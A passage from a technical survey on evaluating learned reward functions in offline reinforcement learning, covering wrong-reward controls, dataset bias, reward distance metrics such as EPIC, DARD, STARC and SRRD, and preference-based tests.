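The same thing would happen if the operator kept recording after a drop, because all episodes would then have the same length. In HalfCheetah, episodes always last 1,000 steps, so length carries no information about quality, and wrong rewards usually did no better than cloning. The expert HalfCheetah data are biased for a different reason. All the recordings come from a near-optimal policy, so the agent can stay in the data only by imitating that policy, and even a negated reward leads to expert behaviour.

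Researchers can create the bias deliberately by choosing when to stop recording. Li and colleagues made datasets for 15 simulated manipulation tasks, each with 10 episodes from a competent program and 100 from a noisy version of it. Failed episodes ended after 500 steps, while successful ones ended with a marker that made the algorithm treat the robot as staying at the goal for ever. ATAC inserted a peg in 82 per cent of trials when trained with the true reward, 88 per cent with zero rewards and 92 per cent with negated ones, compared with 58 per cent for behaviour cloning. Without the marker, these datasets would generally not have this bias.

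Li and colleagues warn, however, that when the data are biased against what the user wants, even the right reward won't produce the right behaviour. In the block-stacking example, if the operator stops recording as soon as the stack is finished and doesn't mark the episode as a success, the six steps with a standing stack are missing. The finished stack then totals −12 even under the true reward, so the algorithm ranks the idle arm higher.

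Filtering the data is another way to influence the policy without changing the reward. Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from 16 datasets of simulated robots, then ran ATAC and a similar algorithm, PSPI, on the rest without a safety penalty. Overall, the results were comparable to those of specialised safe algorithms that used all the data, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle, where safety costs were about two to six times the permitted level.

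### Labelling unlabelled data with zero

In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) deliberately train on wrong rewards. They assume a small dataset with true rewards and a large one with none. Their method, unlabelled data sharing (UDS), gives every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, which they set to zero, instead of learning a reward model from the small dataset. UDS resembles the flat labels in the ORIL experiments, but its labelled data carry true rewards, whereas the flat labels gave every expert state a reward of 1.

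UDS gives unlabelled records a reward of 0, so a state-action pair looks worse the more often it occurs in the unlabelled data. If f is the share of a pair's records that have true rewards, the pair's average reward is f times its true reward. When f is the same for every pair, this only rescales the reward and the best policy stays the same. But f can vary between pairs. Suppose a good grip with a true reward of 1 has 10 labelled records and 990 unlabelled ones, while a poor grip with a true reward of 0.5 has 10 of each. Their average rewards become 0.01 and 0.25, so the poor grip looks much better.

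Yu and colleagues prove a bound that weighs this damage against the benefit of more data. The learned policy's return is at least

the recorded behaviour's return − reward bias − sampling error + improvement from offline RL

where the reward bias is

Σ (d_data − d_π)(1 − f) r/(1 − γ)

The sum runs over state-action pairs, and d_data and d_π are the shares of time that the recorded behaviour and the learned policy spend on each pair. The factor (1 − f)r is how much the zeros lower a pair's reward. If the learned policy visits a valuable pair more often than the recorded behaviour did, that pair reduces the bias.

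The sampling error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records of each state. Adding a million unlabelled steps to 10,000 labelled ones would cut this error to about a tenth if both sets covered the same states equally. The error also grows when the learned policy's actions are rare in the combined data, which is a form of distribution shift. Broad unlabelled data can therefore reduce the error both by adding records and by covering more of the policy's actions. The sampling error contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², compared with 1/(1 − γ) for the reward bias, so extra data are most valuable in long tasks. With γ = 0.99, these factors are 10,000 and 100.

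Yu and colleagues combined 10,000 labelled steps from Hopper with about a million unlabelled ones to see when the trade is worthwhile. The table compares UDS with training on the labelled steps alone and with training on all the steps with their true rewards.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zero labels (UDS) | True rewards for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
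| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

UDS clearly fails when the labelled data are medium and the unlabelled data are random. True rewards for the same steps would have raised the score to 38.9, so the zero rewards caused the failure. Yu and colleagues explain that the medium data already covered the task fairly well, so the random data added reward bias but little useful coverage. They also expect UDS to fail when there are too few unlabelled steps to reduce the sampling error much.

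Adding medium data to expert data also lowered the score, but true rewards did no better than zeros there, so the loss must come from the difficulty of learning from the combined data and not from the wrong labels. A million expert steps alone gave good policies even when every reward was set to zero, because a pessimistic algorithm stays close to the data regardless of the rewards.

A more selective version of UDS keeps only unlabelled steps that have a high value under the algorithm's own pessimistic estimate. This raised the score from 9.9 to 33.2 for medium and random data, and from 64.8 to 78.1 for expert and medium data. According to the theory, the mixture that minimises reward bias favours state-action pairs that are common in the labelled data and likely under the learned policy, so adding the most varied recordings isn't always best.

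UDS also beat learned rewards in most of the comparisons. In two mazes with a simulated walking robot, it scored 83 and 33, while policies trained with a learned reward predictor scored zero. Across four tasks with doors and drawers, UDS succeeded 56 per cent of the time on average and the reward predictor 41 per cent. About 60 per cent of the unlabelled data in those tasks came from successes, so most of the zero rewards UDS assigned were wrong. On one of the four tasks, closing a door, however, the reward predictor succeeded 99 per cent of the time and UDS only 12 per cent.

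Yu and colleagues suggest that the reward predictors generalised poorly from so few labels. They also point out that UDS gives the policy no overestimated rewards to exploit. In the mazes, the predictor learned from just 10,000 expert steps. More varied labels might have helped, but the experiment doesn't test this. Two methods that treated the unlabelled maze data as negative examples also scored zero, so varied negatives without true rewards weren't enough.

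### Finding datasets where the reward matters

These results make it hard to know which benchmarks can test a reward model at all. Shin, Dragan and Brown addressed this by screening 17 D4RL datasets, using a criterion that also appears in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021): a suitable dataset is one on which a zero or constant reward fails. For each dataset, they trained policies with the true reward, with zero on every step, and with the dataset's average reward on every step. They then calculated

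degradation = (T − B)/(T − W)

where T is the score with the true reward, and B and W are the best and worst scores among the zero reward, the average reward and a policy that acts at random. If B is higher than T, the degradation counts as zero. In a small maze, for example, the true reward scored 104.4, the two constant rewards 56.5 and 55.0, and random actions 49.5. The degradation is 47.9/54.9, or 87 per cent.

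Shin and colleagues set the threshold at 20 per cent degradation, and only five datasets met it: two mazes, a traffic-merging task, one of three kitchen datasets and the random HalfCheetah data. Six of the other 12 showed no degradation. On the expert HalfCheetah data, using the average reward gave a slightly higher return than using the true reward, 511 compared with 468.

The choice of dataset affects what later experiments can detect. Shin and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons between recorded segments, choosing the segments in five different ways. They scored the resulting policies on a scale where 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward. On the medium HalfCheetah data, which failed the screen, all five scored between 94 and 103, so a researcher who used only that data would have concluded that all five reward models were excellent. On the larger maze, which passed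 the screen, the scores ranged from 44 to 86.

A dataset can pass the screen without being a demanding test, though. On the random HalfCheetah data, training with the true reward gave a return of 11, while training with zero rewards gave −48. That gap just reaches the threshold, but it is tiny next to the same algorithm's return of about 4,100 on the medium data.

The screen's result also depends on the algorithm. The published scores come from advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which becomes behaviour cloning when all rewards are zero. On the medium-replay Hopper data, AWR did slightly better with the average reward than with the true one, so the dataset failed the screen. In Li and colleagues' experiments, ATAC scored 101.5 on that kind of data with the true reward and at most 77.2 with a wrong one. The reward may therefore seem unnecessary for a dataset only because the algorithm makes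 poor use of it.

Training policies for different behaviours on the same recordings avoids some of these problems. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random 200-step episodes of a cart with a pole attached. They learned separate rewards for balancing the pole, spinning it clockwise and spinning it anticlockwise. In the recordings, the pole spun clockwise for about 71 steps per episode and anticlockwise for about 72. After training, the clockwise policy spun it the requested way for 128 steps and the anticlockwise policy for 190. Episode length can't explain the difference because all the episodes were equally long, and staying in the data can't explain why the same data led to opposite behaviours, so the learned rewards must have made the difference. These rewards came from comparisons, but the same test would work for rewards learned from demonstrations.

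### Diverse data expose reward errors

A pessimistic policy trained on narrow expert data stays close to expert behavior, so it can perform well even with a completely wrong reward. Broad data include both good and bad behavior that a pessimistic policy could stay close to, so which it learns depends on the reward. Li and colleagues found this effect on Walker2D, where the worst of the three wrong rewards lowered ATAC's score by 14 points with the medium data and by 43 points with the more varied medium-replay data. Scores with the true reward were nearly the same on both datasets.

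When high-quality rewards aren't available, a more diverse dataset can make the policy worse, even if the reward model stays the same. For example, if the reward model scores an idle robot arm too highly, the error does no harm until the policy's training data include recordings of an idle arm.

This affects how we should interpret many experiments on diversity. For example, when adding poor episodes lowered ORIL's return on Humanoid Run, the added episodes may have made the reward model worse, or they may have given the policy more opportunities to exploit errors the model already had. Conversely, narrow data can make a reward model look better than it is. If a reward model trained only on expert demonstrations leads to an expert policy, the policy may have succeeded only because it had nothing else to copy.

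Diverse policy data are therefore useful for evaluation even if they don't improve the reward model. When an experiment changes only the reward model's training data, the policy's dataset should contain several kinds of behaviour that last equally long but differ in true return. If the better reward model then leads to a better policy, pessimism alone can't explain the difference.

### Wrong rewards as a control

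Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one. They also propose a score for how strongly a dataset favours good behaviour regardless of the reward:

data bias = J*/(J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated))

J* is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the true returns of policies trained on each wrong reward. If even the worst of these policies reaches J*, the score is infinite. With J* set to 100, ATAC's results give scores of 11.8 for the medium Hopper data and 1.9 for the medium-replay data. The expert data for Hopper and Walker2D have infinite scores.

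A high data-bias score is a clear warning that a good policy is weak evidence that the reward is correct. A low score is harder to interpret. On the random HalfCheetah data, the data-bias score is 1.02, close to its minimum for policies no worse than random, yet ATAC's performance was 2.2 with the true reward and with all three wrong ones. The reward made no difference because the recordings were too poor for ATAC to learn from. The data-bias score also varies between algorithms. For the medium Walker2D data, it is 3.7 with ATAC but only 1.01 with CQL.

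A test of a learned reward therefore needs two baselines, the score with the true reward and the best score with a wrong one. On the medium-replay Hopper data, ATAC scored 101.5 with the true reward and 77.2 with random rewards, a gap of 24.3 points. A learned reward that led to a score of 95 would close 73 per cent of that gap. The same score on the expert HalfCheetah data would mean almost nothing, because ATAC already scores 93.1 with negated rewards and only 94.0 with the true reward.

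The comparison is fair only if researchers test every reward with the same recordings, the same algorithm and the same number of attempts to find good settings. If they tune the algorithm carefully for the learned reward but use default settings for the zero reward, part of the difference will come from the tuning. The control also requires running the policies and measuring their true returns. It can show whether a benchmark result is evidence for a reward model, but a designer who has only recordings and no true reward can't use it.

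## How is a learned reward compared with a known true reward?

Training policies on wrong rewards can show whether a benchmark score depends on the reward, but the score still measures a policy. Because researchers know the true reward on a benchmark, they can also compare the learned reward with it directly, without using a policy.

Comparing a learned reward directly with the true reward can reveal errors that testing a trained policy misses. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) describe a designer who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a reward model that ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on this model goes to A, so its behaviour looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the designer's least preferred outcome.

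### Why subtracting the rewards misleads

The simplest comparison averages the absolute difference between the two rewards across all steps. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that this average can overstate or understate how much the rewards disagree about which policies are better. Multiplying a reward by 100 creates large differences but leaves the ranking of policies the same. A tiny reward and its negative hardly differ at any step, yet they rank policies in opposite orders. Potential shaping also changes the rewards at individual steps without changing the best policy.

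In the earlier example, the block is always on the table or on the stack, and γ = 0.9. The true reward is 1 for each step that begins with the block on the stack. A shaped copy of this reward adds 9 for every step that ends with the block on the stack and subtracts 10 for every step that begins with it there. A wrong reward gives 1 for placing the block and 0 otherwise.

| Block's position and action | True reward | Shaped copy | Wrong reward |
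|---|---|---|---|
| Table, wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Table, place on stack | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Stack, take down | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| Stack, wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The shaped copy leads to the right behaviour, which is to place the block and leave it there. Under the wrong reward, the best policy keeps placing the block and taking it down. Starting from the table, that policy has a true return of 4.7, compared with 9 for the best policy under the true reward. Yet subtraction makes the wrong reward look much closer to the true one, because its average difference is 0.75 and the shaped copy's is 5.

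### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues' distance, called equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC), removes shaping and scale from both rewards. It begins by converting each reward R into a canonical form, a standard version that is the same for all shaped copies of R:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s′ is the state in which the step ends, S and S′ are states drawn independently from a chosen distribution, and A is a randomly drawn action. If shaping lowers the reward of every step that starts in s by 10, it also lowers the average reward from s by 10, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for s′ cancels the shaping at the end of the step, and the last term removes any constant.

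In the block example, suppose both positions are equally likely. Under the shaped copy, the average reward is 4.5 for steps from the table, −4.5 for steps from the stack and 0 overall. The canonical reward for placing the block is therefore 9 + 0.9 × (−4.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × 0 = 0.45. Under the true reward, the corresponding averages are 0, 1 and 0.5, so the canonical reward is also 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

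| Block's position and action | True reward, canonical | Shaped copy, canonical | Wrong reward, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, wait | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.275 |
| Table, place on stack | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.275 |
| Stack, take down | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.225 |
| Stack, wait | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.225 |

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a collection of steps, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into the Pearson distance:

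D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance. The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.1 for ρ = 0.98, 0.5 for ρ = 0.5, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfectly opposite rewards. When all four steps are equally common, the shaped copy is at distance 0 from the true reward. The wrong reward has a correlation of 0.10 with the true reward, which gives a distance of 0.67.

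Even a small drop in correlation from 1 produces a noticeable distance. The distances of about 0.5 that Kim and colleagues measured for REDS correspond to correlations of only about 0.5.

### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for the learned reward has a regret of at most

16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. K resembles a concentrability coefficient. At every moment, neither the best policy nor the learned one may make a transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. As the distance approaches zero, so does the regret.

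For larger distances, the bound is too loose to be useful. In the block example, a policy can make one of the four transitions with certainty at a given moment, so K is 4. The bound for the wrong reward is more than 300, although no policy starting from the table can lose more than 9. The bound guarantees a loss of at most 1 only if the distance is about 0.002 or smaller.

The canonical form doesn't depend on how the environment works, so the bound also applies to new environments with the same states, actions and discount factor, as long as the coverage distribution includes what the policies do there. In one example from Gleave and colleagues, an agent crosses a small grid next to a cliff that carries a large penalty. Two rewards lead to the same best route if the agent always moves as intended, but to different routes if it sometimes slips. Comparing policies trained without slipping would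 not reveal this difference, but the EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27.

### Does the distance predict returns?

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on learned rewards in a simulated maze, where a point has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They generated all the training data from the true reward. They trained one model by regression on reward labels and another on comparisons between trajectories. They trained two more with AIRL, the classifier-based IRL method, one scoring states alone and the other scoring states and actions.

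They then trained new policies by trial and error on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The distances in the table were calculated from steps a random policy took in the original maze. Higher returns (closer to zero) are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
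| Comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distance clearly separated the two good rewards from the two bad ones, even for the new maze. It also closely followed regret as each model trained. But the table includes only four learned rewards, in two widely separated groups, so it provides little evidence about whether a distance of 0.04 is better in practice than 0.07.

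The AIRL results show that a learned reward can be poor even when the policy trained alongside it performs well. AIRL trains a policy and a reward together, and its policies earned −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as much as a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the learned rewards failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the steps AIRL's own policies took but not for the different steps a new policy takes.

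Another direct test compares the total rewards that two functions give to whole episodes, much as Brown and colleagues compared predicted with true returns for T-REX. Gleave and colleagues found that this test can also fail, because shaping adds a different amount to each total when episodes start in different states. In a task where a point moves along a line, the distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56 when computed from the correlation between totals, but below 0.001 when estimated with EPIC.

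### Errors outside the coverage distribution

EPIC can detect an error only if the error affects steps in the coverage distribution. Suppose the operator in the block example stops recording as soon as the block is on the stack, so the distribution contains only waiting at the table and placing the block. The canonical values for those two steps are −0.45 and 0.45 under the true reward, and −0.275 and 0.275 under the wrong one. The two sets of values correlate perfectly, so the wrong reward's distance from the true reward is 0, even though the wrong reward leads the arm to take the stack down again.

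Gleave and colleagues designed a similarly misleading reward, "Mirage", for their maze. It matches the true reward except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on it had a return of about −30. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.02 when measured on steps from a random policy, and on expert steps it was indistinguishable from the true reward's distance to itself. Mixing random and expert behaviour raised the distance to 0.40, because the expert often took the agent around the wall and the random actions then led it away from the goal.

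"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" recommends a coverage distribution that is broad but leaves out implausible steps. The choice of distribution mattered less for the four learned rewards. EPIC ranked them in the same order with random, expert and mixed steps, and each model's distance changed by less than a factor of two.

To test whether diverse data improve a reward model, researchers should compare a model trained on narrow data with one trained on broad data, evaluating both on the same broad set of steps. Testing each model on its own training data could miss the errors caused by narrow data.

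### DARD: keep to possible steps

EPIC's canonical form samples a step's start and end states independently, so it needs rewards for steps that can't happen. For example, a block might be on the floor at one moment and on top of the stack a twentieth of a second later. A hand-written reward formula gives a sensible number for such a jump, but a learned model wasn't trained on any, so its output may be arbitrary.

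Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replace the independent draws with predictions from a transition model, a simulator or network that predicts the next state. The canonical form of their dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD) is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where S′ is a predicted state after s and S″ a predicted state after s′. Shaping still cancels, and DARD then uses the same Pearson distance as EPIC. The last term can still pair states that don't follow each other, but both lie close to the original step, so the reward model is more likely to have seen something similar.

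Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent crosses a space full of moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, computed on steps from a random policy, and the average return of policies trained on that reward. The hand-written reward is correct for possible steps and random for impossible ones.

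| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0.64 | 0.00 | 12.2 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
| Regression, trained on random pairings | 0.01 | 0.01 | 11.9 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 80.4 |
| Comparisons | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC placed the ordinary regression model almost as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward, although policies trained with the model performed very well. When Wulfe and colleagues also trained a regression model on randomly paired actions and next states, like those EPIC uses, the distance fell to 0.01. This is strong evidence that the impossible steps created by random pairing caused the large distance. However, the researchers had chosen the network's inputs in Bouncing Balls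 to make it sensitive to such steps, so the effect may be smaller in other environments.

In Reacher, the comparison-based model had a slightly smaller EPIC distance to the true reward than the regression model, even though it produced far worse policies. DARD ranked the two models correctly, but their distances differed little compared with their returns. The regression model had a distance of 0.05 and a return of 82, while the comparison-based model had a distance of 0.06 and a return of 33. A small DARD distance therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy, and Wulfe and colleagues don't prove a regret bound.

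DARD worked nearly as well with a learned transition model as with a simulator, which helps when researchers have only recordings. But errors in the transition model can make different rewards look alike. With expert steps in Reacher, for instance, the measured distance between the regression model's reward and the true reward fell from 0.18 to 0.14 when a learned transition model replaced the simulator. DARD also works poorly on tasks where a robot moves very little between steps and the reward changes smoothly, because nearby steps then have almost the same reward and the comparison mostly measures noise.

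EPIC's use of impossible steps is sometimes an advantage, because a step that can't happen in the current environment may be possible in another, where the two rewards could lead to different behaviour. DARD assumes that the environment will stay the same.

### STARC: bounds in both directions

Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances called standardised reward comparison (STARC) metrics. Like EPIC, these remove the effects of shaping and scale, but they also remove differences in how a reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes when the expected reward is the same. For example, if a placed block stands half the time, a reward of 2 when it stands and 0 when it falls has the same expected value as a reward of 1 either way, so every policy in that environment has the same expected return under both.

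Their main version begins with a fixed policy π, such as choosing actions at random, and its value function V under the reward in question:

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)]

Here S′ is the actual next state, drawn from the environment. The result measures how much better it is to take action a now and follow π afterwards than to follow π from the start. In the block example, it equals EPIC's canonical form, because random actions lead to each position half the time. STARC then divides each canonical reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. If both steps use Euclidean length, the distance runs from 0 to 2.

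Skalse and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss. Suppose the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Then switching from π₁ to π₂ lowers the true return by at most

U × (best true return − worst true return) × d

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for the environment. This covers imperfect policies as well as optimal ones, which is important for offline RL. If offline training produces a policy that truly earns more than the recorded behaviour under the learned reward, the bound limits how much worse it can be under the true one.

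The paper also proves a lower bound on the worst-case loss in true return. There is always some pair of policies for which choosing the one the learned reward prefers loses at least L × (best true return − worst true return) × d, where L is another positive constant. A large STARC distance therefore means that the learned reward can favor a policy with much lower true return in that environment, though a particular training run may avoid this. Any other distance with both upper and lower bounds of this kind must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

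EPIC has no such lower bound. Skalse and colleagues show that two rewards can be a positive EPIC distance apart and still rank all policies the same way in every environment. They also object that EPIC's upper bound depends on the size of the reward instead of the range of possible returns. If a reward is very large on steps that no policy ever makes, a loss that is small by comparison could still be most of the return any policy can achieve. Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance can give a lower bound on regret for arbitrary environments. STARC avoids this problem by calculating the distance for one particular environment, so it must be recalculated when the environment changes.

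Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the same Euclidean measure. Measuring size and distance by absolute values instead raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. The environments were small and the rewards were fully specified, so the test did not include the errors that learned models make on unfamiliar steps.

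Estimating the distance from samples was harder. In Reacher, a shaped copy of the true reward should be at distance 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with an extra, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. They ranked the rewards correctly but couldn't be used in a regret bound. Skalse and colleagues attribute the inflation to noise, which always adds to the distance because the calculation uses absolute values.

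The STARC paper describes STARC as requiring little computation, which is true in small environments, where the exact calculation takes time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. For larger environments, it suggests training a network to estimate the value function while π runs in the environment. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that this can take about as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. That may be acceptable on a benchmark with a simulator, but with recordings alone, a researcher would have to estimate the value of random behaviour from data that may contain very little of it.

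### A distance for sparse recordings

Nyanhongo and colleagues address the case where rewards are available only for the recorded steps. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 pairs of starting and ending squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can move between fewer than 400 of them. When EPIC estimates its averages from recordings, it divides by the number of steps that full coverage would contain, so missing steps pull the averages towards zero and the shaping no longer cancels out.

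One demonstration used eight states and rewards that were all equal apart from random shaping. With every step recorded, EPIC's canonical reward for one step was the same whatever the shaping. Its standard deviation across shapings rose to 2.8 with a third of the steps missing and 7.4 with 77 per cent missing, compared with an underlying reward of 1.

Nyanhongo and colleagues' sparsity resilient reward distance (SRRD) averages over states that follow each other in the recordings. This alone would leave some shaping, because the states that follow s may differ from those that follow s′. SRRD therefore adds four more averages to cancel the remaining shaping, two of them over steps that start from these following states. Like EPIC and DARD, it finishes by computing the Pearson distance. Nyanhongo and colleagues also prove that regret approaches zero as SRRD does.

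For each method, the shaping left over has a derived upper bound, relative to the size of the rewards. SRRD's bound is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's, assuming that steps consistent with the environment are rarely missing. Part of this advantage comes from the measure itself, because it divides by the number of terms in each formula and SRRD has twice as many as the others.

The main experiment used Bouncing Balls and a grid of 400 squares. Nyanhongo and colleagues recorded steps with rewards from a true reward function and from a shaped copy of it. The distance between the two functions should be 0. As they added recordings, SRRD's distance fell towards 0 sooner than DARD's or EPIC's. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, coverage stayed below 10 per cent however many episodes they recorded. SRRD still did much better than the others, while EPIC did little better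 than a correlation with no correction for shaping.

This experiment tests only whether a distance is near 0 for equivalent rewards, so a useless measure that always gave 0 would have scored perfectly. In another experiment, Nyanhongo and colleagues tested whether the distances could tell different agents apart, which such a measure couldn't do. They computed rewards for agents in seven domains, including robot manipulation, a strategy game and hospital records, and identified each agent by finding the most similar rewards in a labelled set. Across 28 combinations of domain and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. The gains were often small. On hospital records with AIRL rewards, accuracy was 63 per cent for SRRD, 61 for EPIC and 58 for DARD. The experiment didn't test how well the distances predict how much return would be lost by using a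 reward, so it doesn't show that SRRD measures harmful errors better.

SRRD takes more computation than EPIC. The amount, as with DARD, grows with the number of steps compared times the square of the number of samples used for the averages. With 10,000 steps and 1,000 samples, this product is about 1,000 times the corresponding figure for EPIC.

### Choosing a distance

| Distance | Needs, besides both rewards | Guarantee | With narrow data |
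|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Samples of states, actions and steps | Upper bound on regret, including in new environments | Learned rewards can look worse than they are because of impossible steps |
| DARD | A transition model | None proved | Avoids most impossible steps, but inherits errors in the transition model |
| STARC | The environment, or samples from it, and the value of a fixed policy | Upper and lower bounds in one environment | The value estimate becomes unreliable |
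| SRRD | Recorded steps with both rewards | Regret approaches zero with the distance | Cancels shaping best when many steps are missing |

DARD is a reasonable choice for evaluating a reward model learned from a fixed dataset if a good transition model exists and the environment won't change. SRRD is better suited to sparse recordings. EPIC is more informative about new environments if the learned reward is reliable on the steps EPIC uses. STARC has the strongest guarantees in a small simulated environment.

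None of these distances can detect an error that affects only steps missing from the test set. A large distance also doesn't always mean a bad policy in offline RL, because a pessimistic policy may avoid the states where the reward is wrong. The distances are therefore useful alongside policy returns. If more diverse training data lower a model's distance on a fixed test set but leave the return unchanged, the reward model improved on those steps without improving the policy's return.

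All four distances need a reference reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders could learn a proxy from a large human dataset when the true reward is expensive to consult. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new model is within 0.10 of the proxy, the model is within 0.15 of the true reward. But establishing the 0.05 requires access to the true reward at least once. A hospital or factory that learns a reward because it can't write one down has no such access. These distances can therefore validate a reward-learning method on benchmarks, but not the particular reward model that someone intends to use. That model needs tests that don't require a reference reward.

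## How can a reward model be tested when the true reward is unknown?

When the true reward is unknown, people can still watch two recordings and say which one went better. A few dozen of these judgements, together with the logged data, make several tests possible. Each test can expose certain faults in a reward model, but passing all of them doesn't prove the model is right.

### Ranking held-out pairs

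The most direct test uses pairs of episodes that were not part of the reward model's training data. A person picks the better episode in each pair, and the tester counts how often that episode also has the higher total learned reward.

Suppose the reward model for the block-stacking arm is tested on 120 pairs of episodes. In 100 easy pairs, one episode ends with a finished stack and the other with a dropped block. In 20 near-miss pairs, one stack stands and the other topples just after the arm lets go. The model ranks 95 of the easy pairs and 11 of the near misses correctly. Its pooled accuracy is 88 per cent, but its accuracy on the near misses is 55 per cent. Guessing would get at least 11 of the near misses right about 41 per cent of the time. The pooled figure mostly reflects the mix of pairs, and adding 900 easy pairs at the same accuracy would raise it to 94 per cent with no change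 in the model.

Near misses matter most for policy learning, because once a policy can carry a block to the stack, the reward model has to distinguish a careful release from a hasty one. Its score of 55 per cent on these pairs is close to chance, but twenty pairs are too few to be sure. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 34 to 74 per cent, and narrowing it to 10 points either side would take roughly 95 pairs. Most of the human effort should therefore go into near misses.

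Near misses are also the pairs that people find hardest to judge. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), ten people who knew the racing game compared recordings of trained drivers, and two people agreed on 79 per cent of the pairs. If each pair has a right answer and people err independently, each person is right about 88 per cent of the time, so even a perfect reward model would disagree with about one label in eight. Having a second person judge each near miss helps to separate the model's errors from the judges' errors.

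A reward model can be highly accurate on new pairs and still provide a bad reward. Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with over 99 per cent accuracy on test pairs failed to produce good policies. Policies trained on the true reward did well in the same tasks, so the reward models were at fault. The test pairs resembled the training pairs, but the policies trained on the learned rewards behaved in ways that neither set contained.

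### Separating successes from failures

Labelling single episodes as successes or failures is often quicker than comparing pairs. The tester then computes how often a randomly chosen success gets a higher total reward than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. With 30 successes and 40 failures, 70 labels give 1,200 pairs, but the pairs share episodes, so they carry much less information than 1,200 separate judgements.

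This test quickly finds a reward model that ignores whether the task was completed. It can also find a problem with episode length. Suppose a successful episode ends after 100 steps with an average reward of 0.9 per step, while a failed one runs for 400 steps with an average of 0.5. The failed episode has the higher total, 200 against 90. This is a real fault if offline RL will maximise the total, because the policy can get more reward by never finishing the task. Comparing averages would hide the fault, so testers should score episodes the same way the policy's training will. The fix may be to change how the data mark the end of a successful episode, rather than to change the reward model.

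The test does not measure the order within each group. A discriminator reward that gives 0 to both a dropped block and a crushed one can get a perfect score, and so can a model that rates a wobbly stack above a steady one.

### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure of agreement that handles whole rankings and ties. Their trajectory alignment coefficient is

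(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ pairs that only the person ties. The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

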